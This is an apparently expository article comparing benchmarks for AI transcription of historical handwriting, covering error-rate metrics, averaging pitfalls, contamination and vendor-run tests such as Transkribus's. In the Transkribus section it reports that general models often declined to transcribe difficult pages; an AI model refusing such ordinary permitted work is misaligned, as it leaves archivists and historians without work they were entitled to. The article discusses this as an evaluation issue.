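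Results on READ-2016 have not levelled off in the same way, at least for models not trained on it. Teams also do not all use the same version of the dataset. *End-to-end Handwritten Paragraph Text Recognition Using a Vertical Attention Network* (2020), for example, dropped lines with an empty reference transcription and deleted "¬" from the rest.

### General models and Transkribus in 2024

Crosilla and colleagues tested eight vision-language models zero-shot on 1,003 pages from seven public datasets. All eight were available by October 2024. Three were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and five were small open models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. For comparison, they also ran two specialised recognisers on Transkribus: The Text Titan I for English, French and German, and Italian Handwriting M1 for Italian. The table gives the CER.

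| Dataset | Pages | Transkribus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (modern English) | 116 | 9.13% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 2.30% |
| RIMES (modern French) | 100 | 10.71% | 1.63% | 1.69% | 6.47% |
| Bentham (English, 18th–19th c.) | 50 | 7.07% | 10.97% | 16.62% | 8.01% |
| LAM (Italian, 18th c.) | 171 | 25.94% | 20.55% | 33.53% | 28.76% |
| Leopardi (Italian, 19th c.) | 16 | 37.23% | 26.43% | 36.34% | 37.07% |
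| ICDAR2017 (German, French, Italian, 19th c.) | 500 | 14.40% | 41.19% | 60.98% | 58.00% |
| READ-2016 (German, 15th–19th c.) | 50 | 40.63% | 71.17% | 80.20% | 76.37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Transkribus on the modern sets and on Italian, while Transkribus did better on Bentham, ICDAR2017 and READ-2016. Crosilla and colleagues conclude that neither kind of system is better in general. They treat a character error rate above 10% as poor, and Bentham was the only historical set on which any system got below 10%.

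Some of these comparisons may be uneven. Transkribus had used the Bentham papers to train earlier recognisers, so it may have trained The Text Titan I on them too. On IAM, the vision-language models may have had the advantage. Their prompt included an instruction to ignore printed text, and if the images included the top of the IAM form, where the passage is printed, a model could have read it there.

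The results also show that a recogniser's published accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new collection. The Text Titan I has a published average CER of 2.95%, but its best result here was 7.07%. Italian Handwriting M1 has a published average of 6.70%, but scored 25.94% and 37.23% on the two Italian sets.

Crosilla and colleagues attribute the weaker results outside English to a language bias, since most of the models' training text is in English. The table supports this only in part. On modern handwriting, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in French than in English. The large gaps appear only in the historical datasets, where the language, the handwriting and the condition of the page change together.

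These datasets have been online for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Crosilla and colleagues tested for this by hiding three words on each of 100 pages and asking the models to fill them in from the surrounding text, without the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 of the 300 words right and GPT-4o got 17. None of Claude's correct answers were on the IAM pages. The low rates make it unlikely that the models had memorised the texts word for word, but a model might have learned from a page without being able to reproduce it. There is also no baseline for how many words a model could guess from context alone.

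A further test had the models correct their own transcriptions. Each model received the image and its previous transcription, with one prompt about spelling, punctuation and missed words, another about layout, and a third asking for a final check. This rarely helped. GPT-4o's CER fell from 1.75% to 1.39% on IAM but rose from 33.53% to 36.56% on LAM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by less than half a point on RIMES, LAM and Leopardi, but its CER on IAM rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. The largest improvement was about eight points, for GPT-4o on ICDAR2017, which still left its CER above 50%. The published tables give identical results for READ-2016 and ICDAR2017, and the figures labelled Bentham fit ICDAR2017 far better, so the actual Bentham results seem to be missing.

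The failure is not very surprising, because on a second look the model has the same image and the same knowledge of language, and so no new evidence about a doubtful letter. The first prompt also included an instruction to correct "spelling errors", which encourages the model to modernise the spelling of an eighteenth-century page. Newer models might do better with a more careful prompt.

### How CHURRO combined 155 collections

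Seven datasets in four languages leave out most of the world's scripts. *CHURRO* introduces a dataset that covers far more, CHURRO-DS, and a small model trained on it, also called CHURRO. The researchers searched two decades of publications for historical page images with full-page human transcriptions and found 153 usable collections. They added new sets for Persian and Ottoman Turkish. CHURRO-DS has 99,491 pages from the third century BC to the twentieth century, in 14 scripts and 46 "language clusters". A cluster groups a modern language with its older forms, so Old High German counts as German.

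The collections followed different rules, and many had never been used to test software. The researchers converted each page to a single text in reading order, using dataset-specific rules for regular layouts and a vision-language model for irregular ones. They left out editions so modernised that the original text could not be recovered, and aimed for a diplomatic transcription of the rest. A vision-language model restored spacing, line breaks and diacritics from the images, changing less than 5% of the characters. For sixteen datasets with known faults, the researchers reviewed corrections suggested by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also removed about 15,000 near-duplicate pages.

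This made a very large job feasible, but it means that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write some of the references it was later tested on. Any effect on the scores is probably small and would favour Gemini, which came second.

For testing, the researchers set aside 30 random pages for each combination of language and type of document (printed or handwritten) that had enough material. That gave 1,170 pages in 29 languages, 18 of them in print and 21 in handwriting, with 10 appearing in both.

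The score is a similarity instead of an error rate:

similarity = 1 − *d* / max(length of output, length of reference)

Here *d* is the same number of edits that CER counts. If the output is no longer than the reference, the similarity is 100% minus the CER. If the output is longer, the larger divisor keeps the score from falling below zero. The invented letter that a model read perfectly and then partly repeated had a CER of 115%, but it would have a similarity of 46.5%. The measure therefore penalizes extra text less than CER does, so a similarity of 70% doesn't always correspond to a CER of 30%.

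The CHURRO model scored 70.1% on handwriting, up from 42.9% before fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.6%, and the best open model without this training, Qwen 2.5 VL with 72 billion parameters, scored 54.5%. The gap on print was smaller, with CHURRO at 82.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.9%. CHURRO has only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers estimate that it costs about a fifteenth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

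The comparison is between a model trained on these collections and one tested zero-shot. The researchers chose the test pages at random, so the training set will often include other pages from the same volume, sometimes in the same hand and transcribed by the same editors. The result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning a small model is worthwhile for an archive that has already transcribed part of a collection, but much weaker evidence about collections the model has never seen.

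Almost half of the CHURRO model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from two of the 21 languages. CHURRO scored 59.6% in Japanese, compared with Gemini's 18.0%, and 69.1% in Turkish, compared with 45.7%. Gemini scored higher in Arabic, Persian and Norwegian.

The researchers also tried a two-step method in which Microsoft's Azure OCR found the blocks of text and put them in order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each block separately. This scored 40.4% on handwriting, well below the 63.6% that Gemini got from whole pages. Any block that Azure misses or misplaces is lost, and Gemini has to read the rest without the surrounding text.

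An inspection of 50 outputs from the model before and after fine-tuning showed that fine-tuning reduced reading-order errors and removed the major hallucinations, which had appeared in 36% of the outputs. For example, the original model had transcribed an eighteenth-century Dutch letter it could not read as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). Although no major hallucinations remained in the 50 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. In two of the 50 cases, the reference transcription left out part of the page.

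### METATR: sixteen systems in early 2026

*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) compares sixteen systems to help archives choose one. The systems range from small open models to commercial ones such as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all from late 2025. The benchmark uses 453 images, 63% of them handwritten, picked manually from the test sets of 17 existing datasets, including IAM, RIMES and READ-2016. CHURRO-DS supplied 290 of the 453 images, ten for each of its 29 test languages.

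General vision-language models received one instruction: "Extract the text from this image. Do not add any context." Models built for text recognition used the prompts their makers recommend. Before scoring, Boillet and colleagues lowercased the model's output and the reference transcription and replaced line breaks with spaces. Punctuation and abbreviations still affected the scores, although the prompt gave no guidance on either.

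Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest CER on handwriting, at 28.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 31.2%. Mistral OCR came next at 43.6%, and GPT-5.1 was at 59.5%. These rates are far higher than the 1.67% that Generative History gives for Gemini 3 Pro on English documents. But the averages cover collections of very different difficulty:

| Handwritten collection | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
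| RIMES (modern French) | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| IAM (modern English) | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| DIY History (English, various documents) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| HORAE (Latin books of hours) | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| NorHand (Norwegian, 19th–20th c.) | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| DAI-CRETDHI (French parish and civil records, 1600–1800) | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Esposalles (17th-century marriage records) | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| ScribbleLens (Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th c.) | 49.7% | 27.8% |
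| READ-2016 (German council minutes) | 56.3% | 48.8% |

None of the rows is close to Gemini's average of 28.5%. An archive with English letters should expect far fewer errors than that, and one with early modern German records should expect many more. The overall ranking also helps little, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini on five of these nine collections. Most rows cover only about ten pages, so small differences mean little.

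On READ-2016, Claude Opus 4.5's CER is about 22 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about a year earlier, but it was measured on fewer pages and scored differently, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of progress. The improvement is real, but the CER is still far above the 13.7% of the pipeline that Vidal and colleagues trained on these minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse on print (53.5%) than on handwriting, which seems odd for a model that reads difficult hands fairly well. Its CER on the printed Finnish pages was 75.8%, compared with 19.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Image size may explain this. Boillet and colleagues mention that commercial services may shrink an image before the model receives it, and shrinking would affect small newspaper type most.

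Higher accuracy came with slower processing. Gemini 3 Pro took about ten seconds per 100 words, while PeroOCR, an open specialised system, took a quarter of a second on the researchers' own hardware.

### How a few pages dominate an average

Some results in METATR are hard to interpret as measures of reading ability. On DIY History, a set of twenty English pages, Mistral's medium and large models had CERs of 10.0% and 16.3%, but its small model had a CER of 590.2%. The number of edits between two texts is never more than the length of the longer one, so the small model must have written several times as much text as the pages contain. It probably repeated itself on one or a few pages until it reached the length limit.

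A made-up example shows how much depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a model transcribes nine pages of 1,000 characters and gets 50 characters wrong on each. It also transcribes a note of 200 characters perfectly, but then adds 8,000 characters of repetition. For the same ten outputs:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ten pages' CERs | 404.5% |
| All errors divided by all reference characters | 91.8% |
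| Mean similarity, as in *CHURRO* | 85.7% |
| Median CER | 5% |

The figures in METATR fit the second method. The open model Qwen3-VL had a CER of 5.4% on the ten Dutch pages from CHURRO-DS and 55.1% on the ten from ScribbleLens. Weighting every page equally would give an average of about 30%, but the published Dutch figure is 17.4%, which implies that the CHURRO-DS pages contain about three times as much text as the ScribbleLens pages. Long pages therefore count for more, and one handwritten English page in the benchmark has 20,695 characters, about sixty times as many as a typical IAM paragraph.

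Such runaway outputs distort comparisons between systems. On handwriting as a whole, Mistral's small model had a CER of 280.7%, the worst of the sixteen, while its medium model had 60.0%. The gap may reflect how often the small model fails to stop more than how well it reads. A user could catch most of these failures automatically by flagging any output much too long for its page, while ordinary misreadings are harder to detect. But runaway outputs are still failures, and the length adjustment that Crosilla and colleagues applied before scoring would have hidden them.

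Boillet and colleagues also rank the systems on each collection and average the ranks, which limits how much any one page can distort the overall comparison. *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, a test on printed natural-history books, uses confidence intervals instead of ranks and distinguishes models that misread letters from those that invent text or repeat it endlessly. The median CER and the share of pages with runaway output are probably more useful than any single mean for choosing a system.

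### Training data that resembles the test

The CHURRO model had the third-best average rank in METATR, behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Boillet and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training data, which closely resembles their test. The test pages were not in its training set, as far as anyone can tell, but 29 of the 45 collections used in the ranking come from CHURRO-DS.

The CHURRO model can be far more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro on pages from CHURRO-DS. Its CER was 24.2% on handwritten Greek, against Gemini's 45.8%, and 29.7% on handwritten Turkish, against 63.6%. Gemini does better on collections from outside CHURRO-DS. The CHURRO model had a CER of 16.7% on DIY History, against Gemini's 4.3%, 24.7% on the Latin books of hours, against 7.4%, and 106.9% on modern Chinese handwriting, against 5.0%. ScribbleLens is also part of CHURRO-DS, so it is not an outside collection.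 The published totals for Dutch imply that the CHURRO model's CER on ScribbleLens was about 16%, well below Claude's 27.8%.

The model is third by average rank but sixth by average CER on handwriting, at 58.1%, partly because of runaway outputs. Its CER in Persian was 206.5%, although *CHURRO* reports a similarity of 78.0% for it on a larger set of Persian pages.

The same caution applies to tests that a company runs on its own material. Transkribus reports that The Text Titan I ter makes 30% fewer character errors than its predecessor, which Crosilla and colleagues tested, and about a third as many as the best general model Transkribus tried. The company sampled the test pages from its own collection of historical documents. If the training pages come from the same collection, the specialised recogniser has an advantage that it would not have on an unfamiliar archive.

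### What an average hides about rare scripts

In *CHURRO*, each of the 21 handwritten languages counts for a little under 5% of the average score. If the CHURRO model's score for Khmer rose from 25.7% to 95.7%, which would turn useless transcriptions into good ones, its average would rise by only 3.3 points. Small improvements in French, Italian, Spanish and other languages that the model already reads fairly well could raise the average by a similar amount.

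Reporting results by language helps, but it can also mislead, because a language combines easy and hard material. The similarity scores in *CHURRO* for languages with both kinds of page make this clear:

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro, print | Gemini 2.5 Pro, handwriting | CHURRO model, print | CHURRO model, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Latin | 87.5 | 66.5 | 92.0 | 70.9 |
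| Japanese | 61.7 | 18.0 | 74.1 | 59.6 |
| Sanskrit | 89.7 | 15.8 | 93.1 | 21.5 |
| Chinese | 6.6 | 74.6 | 6.2 | 78.2 |

Both models read printed Sanskrit well and handwritten Sanskrit very badly, so ignorance of the language cannot be the main problem. In Chinese, they read handwriting better than print. The printed pages include many two-page newspaper images with vertical text and irregular columns, and the handwritten ones are evidently much simpler. Gemini 3 Pro can read Chinese script, with a CER of 5.0% on modern handwriting. METATR's table by language gives it a CER of 73.1% for Chinese because that figure also includes the pages from CHURRO-DS, where its CER was 83.5%.

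Very low scores can also point to a fault in the references. *CHURRO* calculates the score from choosing the best output among all the systems for each page. This score is only 26.1% for handwritten Sanskrit and 32.9% for Khmer. It may be that no system can read these pages, but the scores could be similar if the references were incomplete or followed conventions that no model could predict.

The number of languages in a benchmark can overstate its coverage too. METATR covers 29, but eight of them, including Bangla, Hindi and Polish, appear only in print, because CHURRO-DS and the other datasets have no handwritten test pages for them. Neither benchmark tests any language native to Africa. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a model can read handwriting in any of these languages.

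*GlotOCR Bench*, by Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, tests models on images of text in more than 100 scripts, rendered in ordinary computer fonts. Most models worked well on fewer than ten scripts, and even the best worked well on fewer than thirty. A model that cannot read a script in a clean font is very unlikely to read it in a scribe's handwriting.

METATR's first version has no results for models released after early 2026. Its makers plan further versions with a private test set, so that developers cannot tune their models to it. RISE, a group at the University of Basel, publishes results for newer models on fifteenth-century German manuscripts. The task includes finding folio numbers and separating marginal additions from the main text, and the score, out of 100, combines approximate text matching with CER. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4, GPT-6 Astra 87.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 84.2. An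 earlier run of Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3, so differences of a point between models may be due to chance.

These scores suggest that models from 2026 can produce usable draft transcriptions of some medieval German hands. The scores cannot be converted into a CER or compared with the results on READ-2016, and they don't show whether the same models have improved on Khmer, Hebrew or handwritten Sanskrit.

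## Tests that historians and archives build from their own documents

Historians, archives and software companies also test models on the kinds of documents they work with, because an average score that includes Khmer and Ottoman Turkish is of little use to an archive of nineteenth-century letters. These tests are closer to real tasks, but whoever runs one also chooses the pages, the prompt and the scoring rules, and may benefit from a particular result.

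### Humphries and Leddy's fifty documents

The claim that AI has solved English handwriting rests largely on a test by the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy. In November 2025 they tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, totaling about 10,000 words. They used a version of the program introduced in their paper *Unlocking the Archives* (*Historical Methods*, 2025), which sends batches of page images to commercial vision-language models. The test set includes letters, legal documents, minutes and journals from North America and Britain. They chose documents to represent the handwriting and image quality they usually deal with, so the set is not a random sample of any archive.

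In their prompt, they requested an exact transcription that kept the original spelling, capitals, punctuation and line breaks, put insertions and marginal notes where the author had meant them to go, and left out archival stamps. Before scoring, they standardized quotation marks and removed extra spaces and formatting such as underlining.

Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 1.67% and a WER of 4.42% on the strict measure, which counts every remaining difference as an error. A modified measure leaves out punctuation, capitals and some cases of ambiguous text or formatting, which lowers the CER by 59% to 0.69% and the WER by 70% to 1.33%. Punctuation in old letters is often ambiguous, so the modified rates are a fair guide for someone who wants to read or search the text, but an editor who has to reproduce the punctuation needs the strict rates.

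| Model | Tested | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| OpenAI's model | November 2025 | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
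| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |

The last two rows are later runs on the same documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the model it replaced, although Humphries ran it at a higher temperature, which makes the output vary more. He also found Claude Opus 4.8 worse than Opus 4.7, and suspects that the companies do not optimise their models for old handwriting. Google has since withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody can repeat the run that gave the best result.

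A follow-up in Generative History started with Gemini 3 Pro's transcription, which had 139 errors, not counting punctuation and capitalization. A person then checked every place where Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 differed from it, and found 106 of the errors. Correcting them lowered the strict CER to 1.25% and the modified CER to 0.23%. These rates are not comparable with those in the table because they reflect the combined work of three models and a human reviewer.

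The test's 100,000 words come from reading the same 50 documents ten times. With the temperature at zero, Gemini 3 Pro produced almost the same transcription each time. The repetition shows that the result is stable for these documents, but does not make it more certain for others. Humphries and Leddy also compared settings on the same documents they used for the published score. Choosing the best of several settings this way makes a score look somewhat better than it would on new pages.

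### The errors that remained

Generative History classifies 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors as changes from what was on the page to something more usual, such as standard capitals, punctuation or spelling. Names and numbers account for 6%, and most of the rest concern formatting. The post reports no hallucinations, meaning text not derived from the page, and only 20 substitutions such as *these* for *those* in 10,040 words. The total number of misread words is higher, at about 134, based on the modified WER of 1.33%.

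A substitution can be serious even if it isn't a hallucination in this sense. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) describes an informal test by an editor of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. Gemini 3 Pro correctly read nearly every word of a page by Thurlow Weed, a party boss with notoriously bad handwriting. In another letter, it misread "Vetos" as "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

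The editor also found that where an author had written one word over another, Gemini could read neither word, and it then disputed the editor's correct reading. A test on mostly clean pages could miss this problem. The project will use Gemini for first drafts at most, and will still have at least two people check each letter four times in all. The editor did not count errors, so the test provides examples but no error rate.

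Results also depended on the amount of "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that many recent models can write out before they answer. Users can set how much a model does. According to Generative History, scores for Gemini 3 Pro were up to 75% better with thinking at its minimum than at the low or high setting, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic also did best with the least thinking. Humphries suspects that a model often reads a word correctly at first and then abandons that reading as it reasons. He saw this with a trick picture of a clock, where the model's reasoning had the right time within seconds and later abandoned it. The explanation is plausible for handwriting and fits the tests by Crosilla and colleagues in which a second look rarely helped, but the clock example doesn't show that the same thing happens with handwriting.

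### Transkribus's tests of its own recognisers

Transkribus has published the opposite result, in which its own recogniser made far fewer errors than the general models. *The new Text Titan I ter*, by Noble, describes a test on 2,000 pages in 13 languages, all in Latin script, which the company drew from its collection of 7 million pages from about 9,000 archival sources. The general models date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the character error rate (CER) for whole pages, and the language rows mix handwriting and print.

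| Pages | Text Titan I ter | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| All handwriting | 10.8% | 35.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| All print | 3.9% | 10.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English | 11.5% | 22.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| French | 9.1% | 23.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Dutch | 7.2% | 24.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| German | 8.6% | 34.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

Transkribus sells access to Text Titan I ter, so it has a financial interest in this comparison. That does not make the figures wrong, but the test's design favours its product. Although the company kept the test pages out of its training data, it probably trained on other pages from the same 9,000 sources.

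The other choice was to count each refusal as a CER of 100%. Noble writes that general models often declined to transcribe difficult pages. A refusal is a failure for the user, but if Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused a fifth of the handwritten pages, for example, its CER on the rest would have been about 19%, and the gap would look quite different. Noble doesn't give the actual share of refusals or the prompt, which can affect how often a model refuses. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best general model on German pages, which may be a sign that something besides reading ability affected the scores.

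The company's pages also seem to be harder than Humphries and Leddy's. According to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% of the words wrong on the historians' documents. On Transkribus's English pages, the best general model got 22.5% of the characters wrong. Text Titan I ter got 11.5% wrong on those pages, while *Generative History* reports about 8% for Transkribus on English documents without fine-tuning. The tests support different choices of software, and the choice of pages could explain much of the disagreement.

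Prokop (2026) announced a successor to Text Titan I in June 2026, in *Introducing Text Titan II*. Transkribus trained the new model on more than 250 million words, compared with 31 million for Text Titan I ter. The company reports that the new model's CER is about 47% lower on average than the original Text Titan I's. The test used 2,016 pages, sampled to represent what people process on the platform and then checked by hand. Of these pages, 81% are handwritten, and the most common languages are German (34%), English (13%), Dutch (12%) and French (10%).

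If the two test sets are about equally hard, Text Titan II should have a CER of roughly 8% on handwriting. That would be a large improvement for a recogniser that needs no training on the user's pages. However, the main comparison is with the company's earlier product, so it does not show whether Text Titan II is still ahead of general models from late 2025 and 2026.

Prokop argues that pages from the platform make a harder and more realistic test than a handful of historical collections. This is probably true for German or Dutch administrative records. But the sample represents people who already use Transkribus, and it covers only Latin script. Prokop also advises users that their own documents are the best test.

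### Medieval German in the Basel benchmark

The University of Basel's RISE Humanities Data Benchmark (2026) publishes its images, prompts, references and every model's answers, and its makers do not sell a recogniser. By November 2026 it had 13 tasks, with references defined by specialists in the material. The article *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (2026) describes the datasets as deliberately small and specific to one task.

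Only one of the tasks is a pure test of reading old handwriting. The *medieval manuscripts* task in the RISE Humanities Data Benchmark uses 12 pages from a mid-fifteenth-century Basel manuscript in which Hans Rot and his son Peter recount their pilgrimages to Jerusalem. Two scribes wrote the manuscript. The model has to produce a diplomatic transcription, with special characters for the abbreviation signs, and return the folio number, the main text and each marginal note as separate fields.

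As of 20 November 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon shared the best CER, 8.8%, and the median of 118 tests was 29.6%. RISE publishes scores out of 100 for this task, which are 100 minus this CER. It differs from an ordinary CER because the program calculates a rate for each field, averages the fields on a page and then averages the pages, so a one-digit folio number counts as much as a main text of several hundred characters.

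Suppose a model transcribes a 500-character text with 20 errors and misreads a one-digit folio number. It gets 21 of 501 characters wrong, or 4.2%, but the page's CER is 52%, the average of 4% for the text and 100% for the folio number. Averaging can also make a result look better. In the RISE Humanities Data Benchmark's stored run of Claude Fable 5 from July 2026, the CER is 0.9% for one page and 12.7% for all twelve. The first page has only two fields, and the model got the folio number right, so the CER of its main text must have been about 1.8%.

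A mistake in the reference also affected scores. One page carries the folio number 69, but the reference left that field empty until October 2026, so a model that read the number correctly got no credit for the field. After the correction, the CER of Claude Fable 5's best run fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. That 2.8-point drop equals the full weight of one field, since the test scores three fields on each of twelve pages.

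The benchmark has only twelve pages, too few to separate the leading models. RISE marks 29 models as tied for first place because their differences are within sampling error. The group includes GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 from a year earlier, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that costs about $1 per thousand pages, compared with $69 for Claude Fable 5. The tie is not evidence that the small model reads as well as the large one. Marginal notes were much harder to read than the main text, with a median CER per page of 37% for the first marginal note and 19% for the main text.

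### Extracting facts, and why one model's runs differ

Most of the other tasks measure whether a model can return particular facts from a record, such as the names in a set of minutes or the salary on a personnel card. The table shows scores out of 100 from autumn 2026, before the correction to the manuscript reference. The scores for the rosters and personnel cards come from RISE Humanities Data Benchmark, and the rest come from RISE Humanities Data Benchmark's *Benchmark Results*.

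| Task | Writing | Best run | Claude Sonnet 5.5, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss personnel cards, 1941–1961 | typed, printed and handwritten | 98.2 (Qwen 3.5 397B, Muse Spark 1.3) | 97.7 and 97.5 |
| Nurses' duty rosters | printed and handwritten | 96.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | 95.0 and 1.4 |
| Minutes of a mining company, 1930s–1960s | typed and handwritten | 95.5 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 92.0 and 25.4 |
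| Library catalogue cards | typed, printed and handwritten | 91.4 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 91.4 and 91.0 |
| Swiss business letters | typed and handwritten | 89.0 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 63.0 and 52.0 |
| Bibliographic data | printed | 82.8 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 78.7 and 31.6 |
| Medieval manuscripts | handwritten | 88.4 (Claude Fable 5) | 85.9 and 85.2 |

The best models extract facts from twentieth-century forms and cards very well. These sources have a fixed layout and much of their text is typed, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the models read older, purely handwritten records.

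Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores on the same rosters range from excellent to almost useless, and the most likely cause of the lowest scores is how it formatted its answers rather than how well it read the rosters. The scoring program expects a fixed structure of labelled fields and may give no credit for correct facts in the wrong place. RISE Humanities Data Benchmark documents such a case, in which Claude Opus 5 came 87th of 93 models on the duty rosters because it had wrapped most of its answers in an extra label the task did not call for.

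Long reasoning can have the same effect. RISE limits the length of each answer, including thinking, and in September 2026 it halved the limit to 16,384 tokens. Gemini 4 Neon, one of the strongest models of November 2026, used up the limit on every manuscript page, so all its answers were empty or cut off. It ranks in the last group on that task, below far less capable models. Its score correctly reflects what happened under these settings but doesn't show whether it can read the manuscript.

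Test conditions can also differ between runs. For a task on lists of companies, one RISE Humanities Data Benchmark run used a prompt of two short lines and a temperature of 0.5, while the manuscript run from July 2026 used a page of instructions and a temperature of zero. The business letters came in several sets, and the ranking previously counted a model's best run on any set, even though models scored higher on the unsigned letters. RISE now ranks models on all 57 letters.

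A researcher who plans to feed the output straight into a database needs to know if a model ignores the required format. A longer limit or a few lines of code can often fix this, but a person has to go back to the card to correct a misread salary. A single score combines both kinds of failure. Because RISE stores each answer, anyone can check which kind caused a low score.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro scores 1.67% on one test and 28.5% on another

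Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate (CER) of 1.67% on Humphries and Leddy's documents and 28.5% on the handwritten pages of METATR, a benchmark of 29 languages. Most of the gap comes from differences between the pages, since METATR's average also covers unfamiliar scripts and difficult European handwriting. The METATR pages most like Humphries and Leddy's documents are DIY History, twenty pages of English handwriting from a University of Iowa transcription site. The CER on those pages was 4.3%, so using them alone removes about 24 of the 27 percentage points between the two results.

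Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 5.4% on French personal papers from the First World War, close to its result on DIY History. In a comment on the Generative History post, one reader reported excellent results on clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese handwriting, and concluded that the difficulty comes from the handwriting rather than the language. The figures for Western European languages fit this conclusion, but it may not hold for scripts that the model has rarely seen.

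English doesn't guarantee a low error rate either. Boillet and colleagues report a CER of 23.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on the English pages that METATR took from CHURRO-DS, some of which are printed. Layout and length are probably reasons for the high rate. One handwritten page is so long that it counts as much in METATR's average as 19 documents of the length that the historians used.

That leaves the gap between 1.67% and 4.3%. If the pages of DIY History were simply harder, other models should also have done worse on them, but they did not:

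| Model | Humphries and Leddy, strict CER | DIY History, CER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's model (GPT-5.1 on DIY History) | 16.81% | 12.9% |

METATR ignores capitalization, which slightly lowers all the error rates in the last column, and the two tests may have used different OpenAI models. Even so, only Gemini did worse on DIY History, which suggests that the difference comes from how the two teams ran it. Humphries and Leddy used a detailed prompt, high image resolution, a temperature of zero and as little thinking as possible. Boillet and colleagues gave every general model the same two-sentence instruction and kept the default settings, with Gemini's thinking mode on.

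If "up to 75% better" means that minimal thinking cut the error rate by up to three quarters, then more thinking could have raised Gemini's 1.67% to as much as 6.7%, which would more than explain the gap. Other evidence for the effect is mixed. On socOCRbench, a private benchmark, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on handwriting with minimal and with low thinking. The gap could also be due to chance, since the test had only twenty pages and a single page that the model largely skipped could add several points to the average error rate.

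Both results are valid. An archive of English letters in ordinary handwriting could reasonably expect a character error rate of about 2% to 4% from Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the settings.

### Contamination and private test sets

Humphries and Leddy tried to choose documents that were not in the models' training data, but they could not be sure, because Google does not disclose what it trains on. They have also been sending the same images to commercial services for about two years, and each company's terms of use determine whether it may train on them.

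Publishing a test makes it less useful for evaluating later models. In his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, the historian Dan Cohen describes using a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote from Cork in 1850 as a quick test of new models. An early attempt misread *Cork* as *Cock* and garbled several lines, while Gemini 3 Pro's transcription stunned him. The newsletter printed the transcription, so later models may have been trained on it.

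The Basel manuscript pages carry the same risk because the images and the reference have been public since October 2025. There is no clear sign of an effect so far. Claude Opus 4.5 is tied with the best models of 2026, although Anthropic released it in November 2025 and had probably trained it before the pages were public. But with only twelve pages, a moderate advantage from contamination would be hard to see.

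Keeping the test pages private avoids much of this problem. socOCRbench does this, and tests models on the kinds of documents that social scientists use, such as handwritten census records, logbooks and forms. In March 2026 its maker introduced a version with 280 full-page images from five world regions. Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions of handwritten text had an average similarity of 0.68 to the reference transcriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. That is not far from its result on METATR, whose pages are public. This suggests that contamination did not greatly improve the METATR score, but the evidence is weak because the two tests use different pages.

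The private benchmark also supports Humphries's finding that a newer model can be worse at reading handwriting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65 on handwritten text, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro. It still ranks first overall because the overall score includes tables, where it did much better.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect the pages, check the reference transcriptions or recalculate a score. In February 2026 the maker of socOCRbench fixed a fault in the scoring program, which had deleted the whole answer whenever a model enclosed its text in code-formatting marks. Users of the ranking could not have discovered this themselves. The risk is greater with Transkribus's internal benchmark, because the company that holds the pages also sells one of the systems compared.

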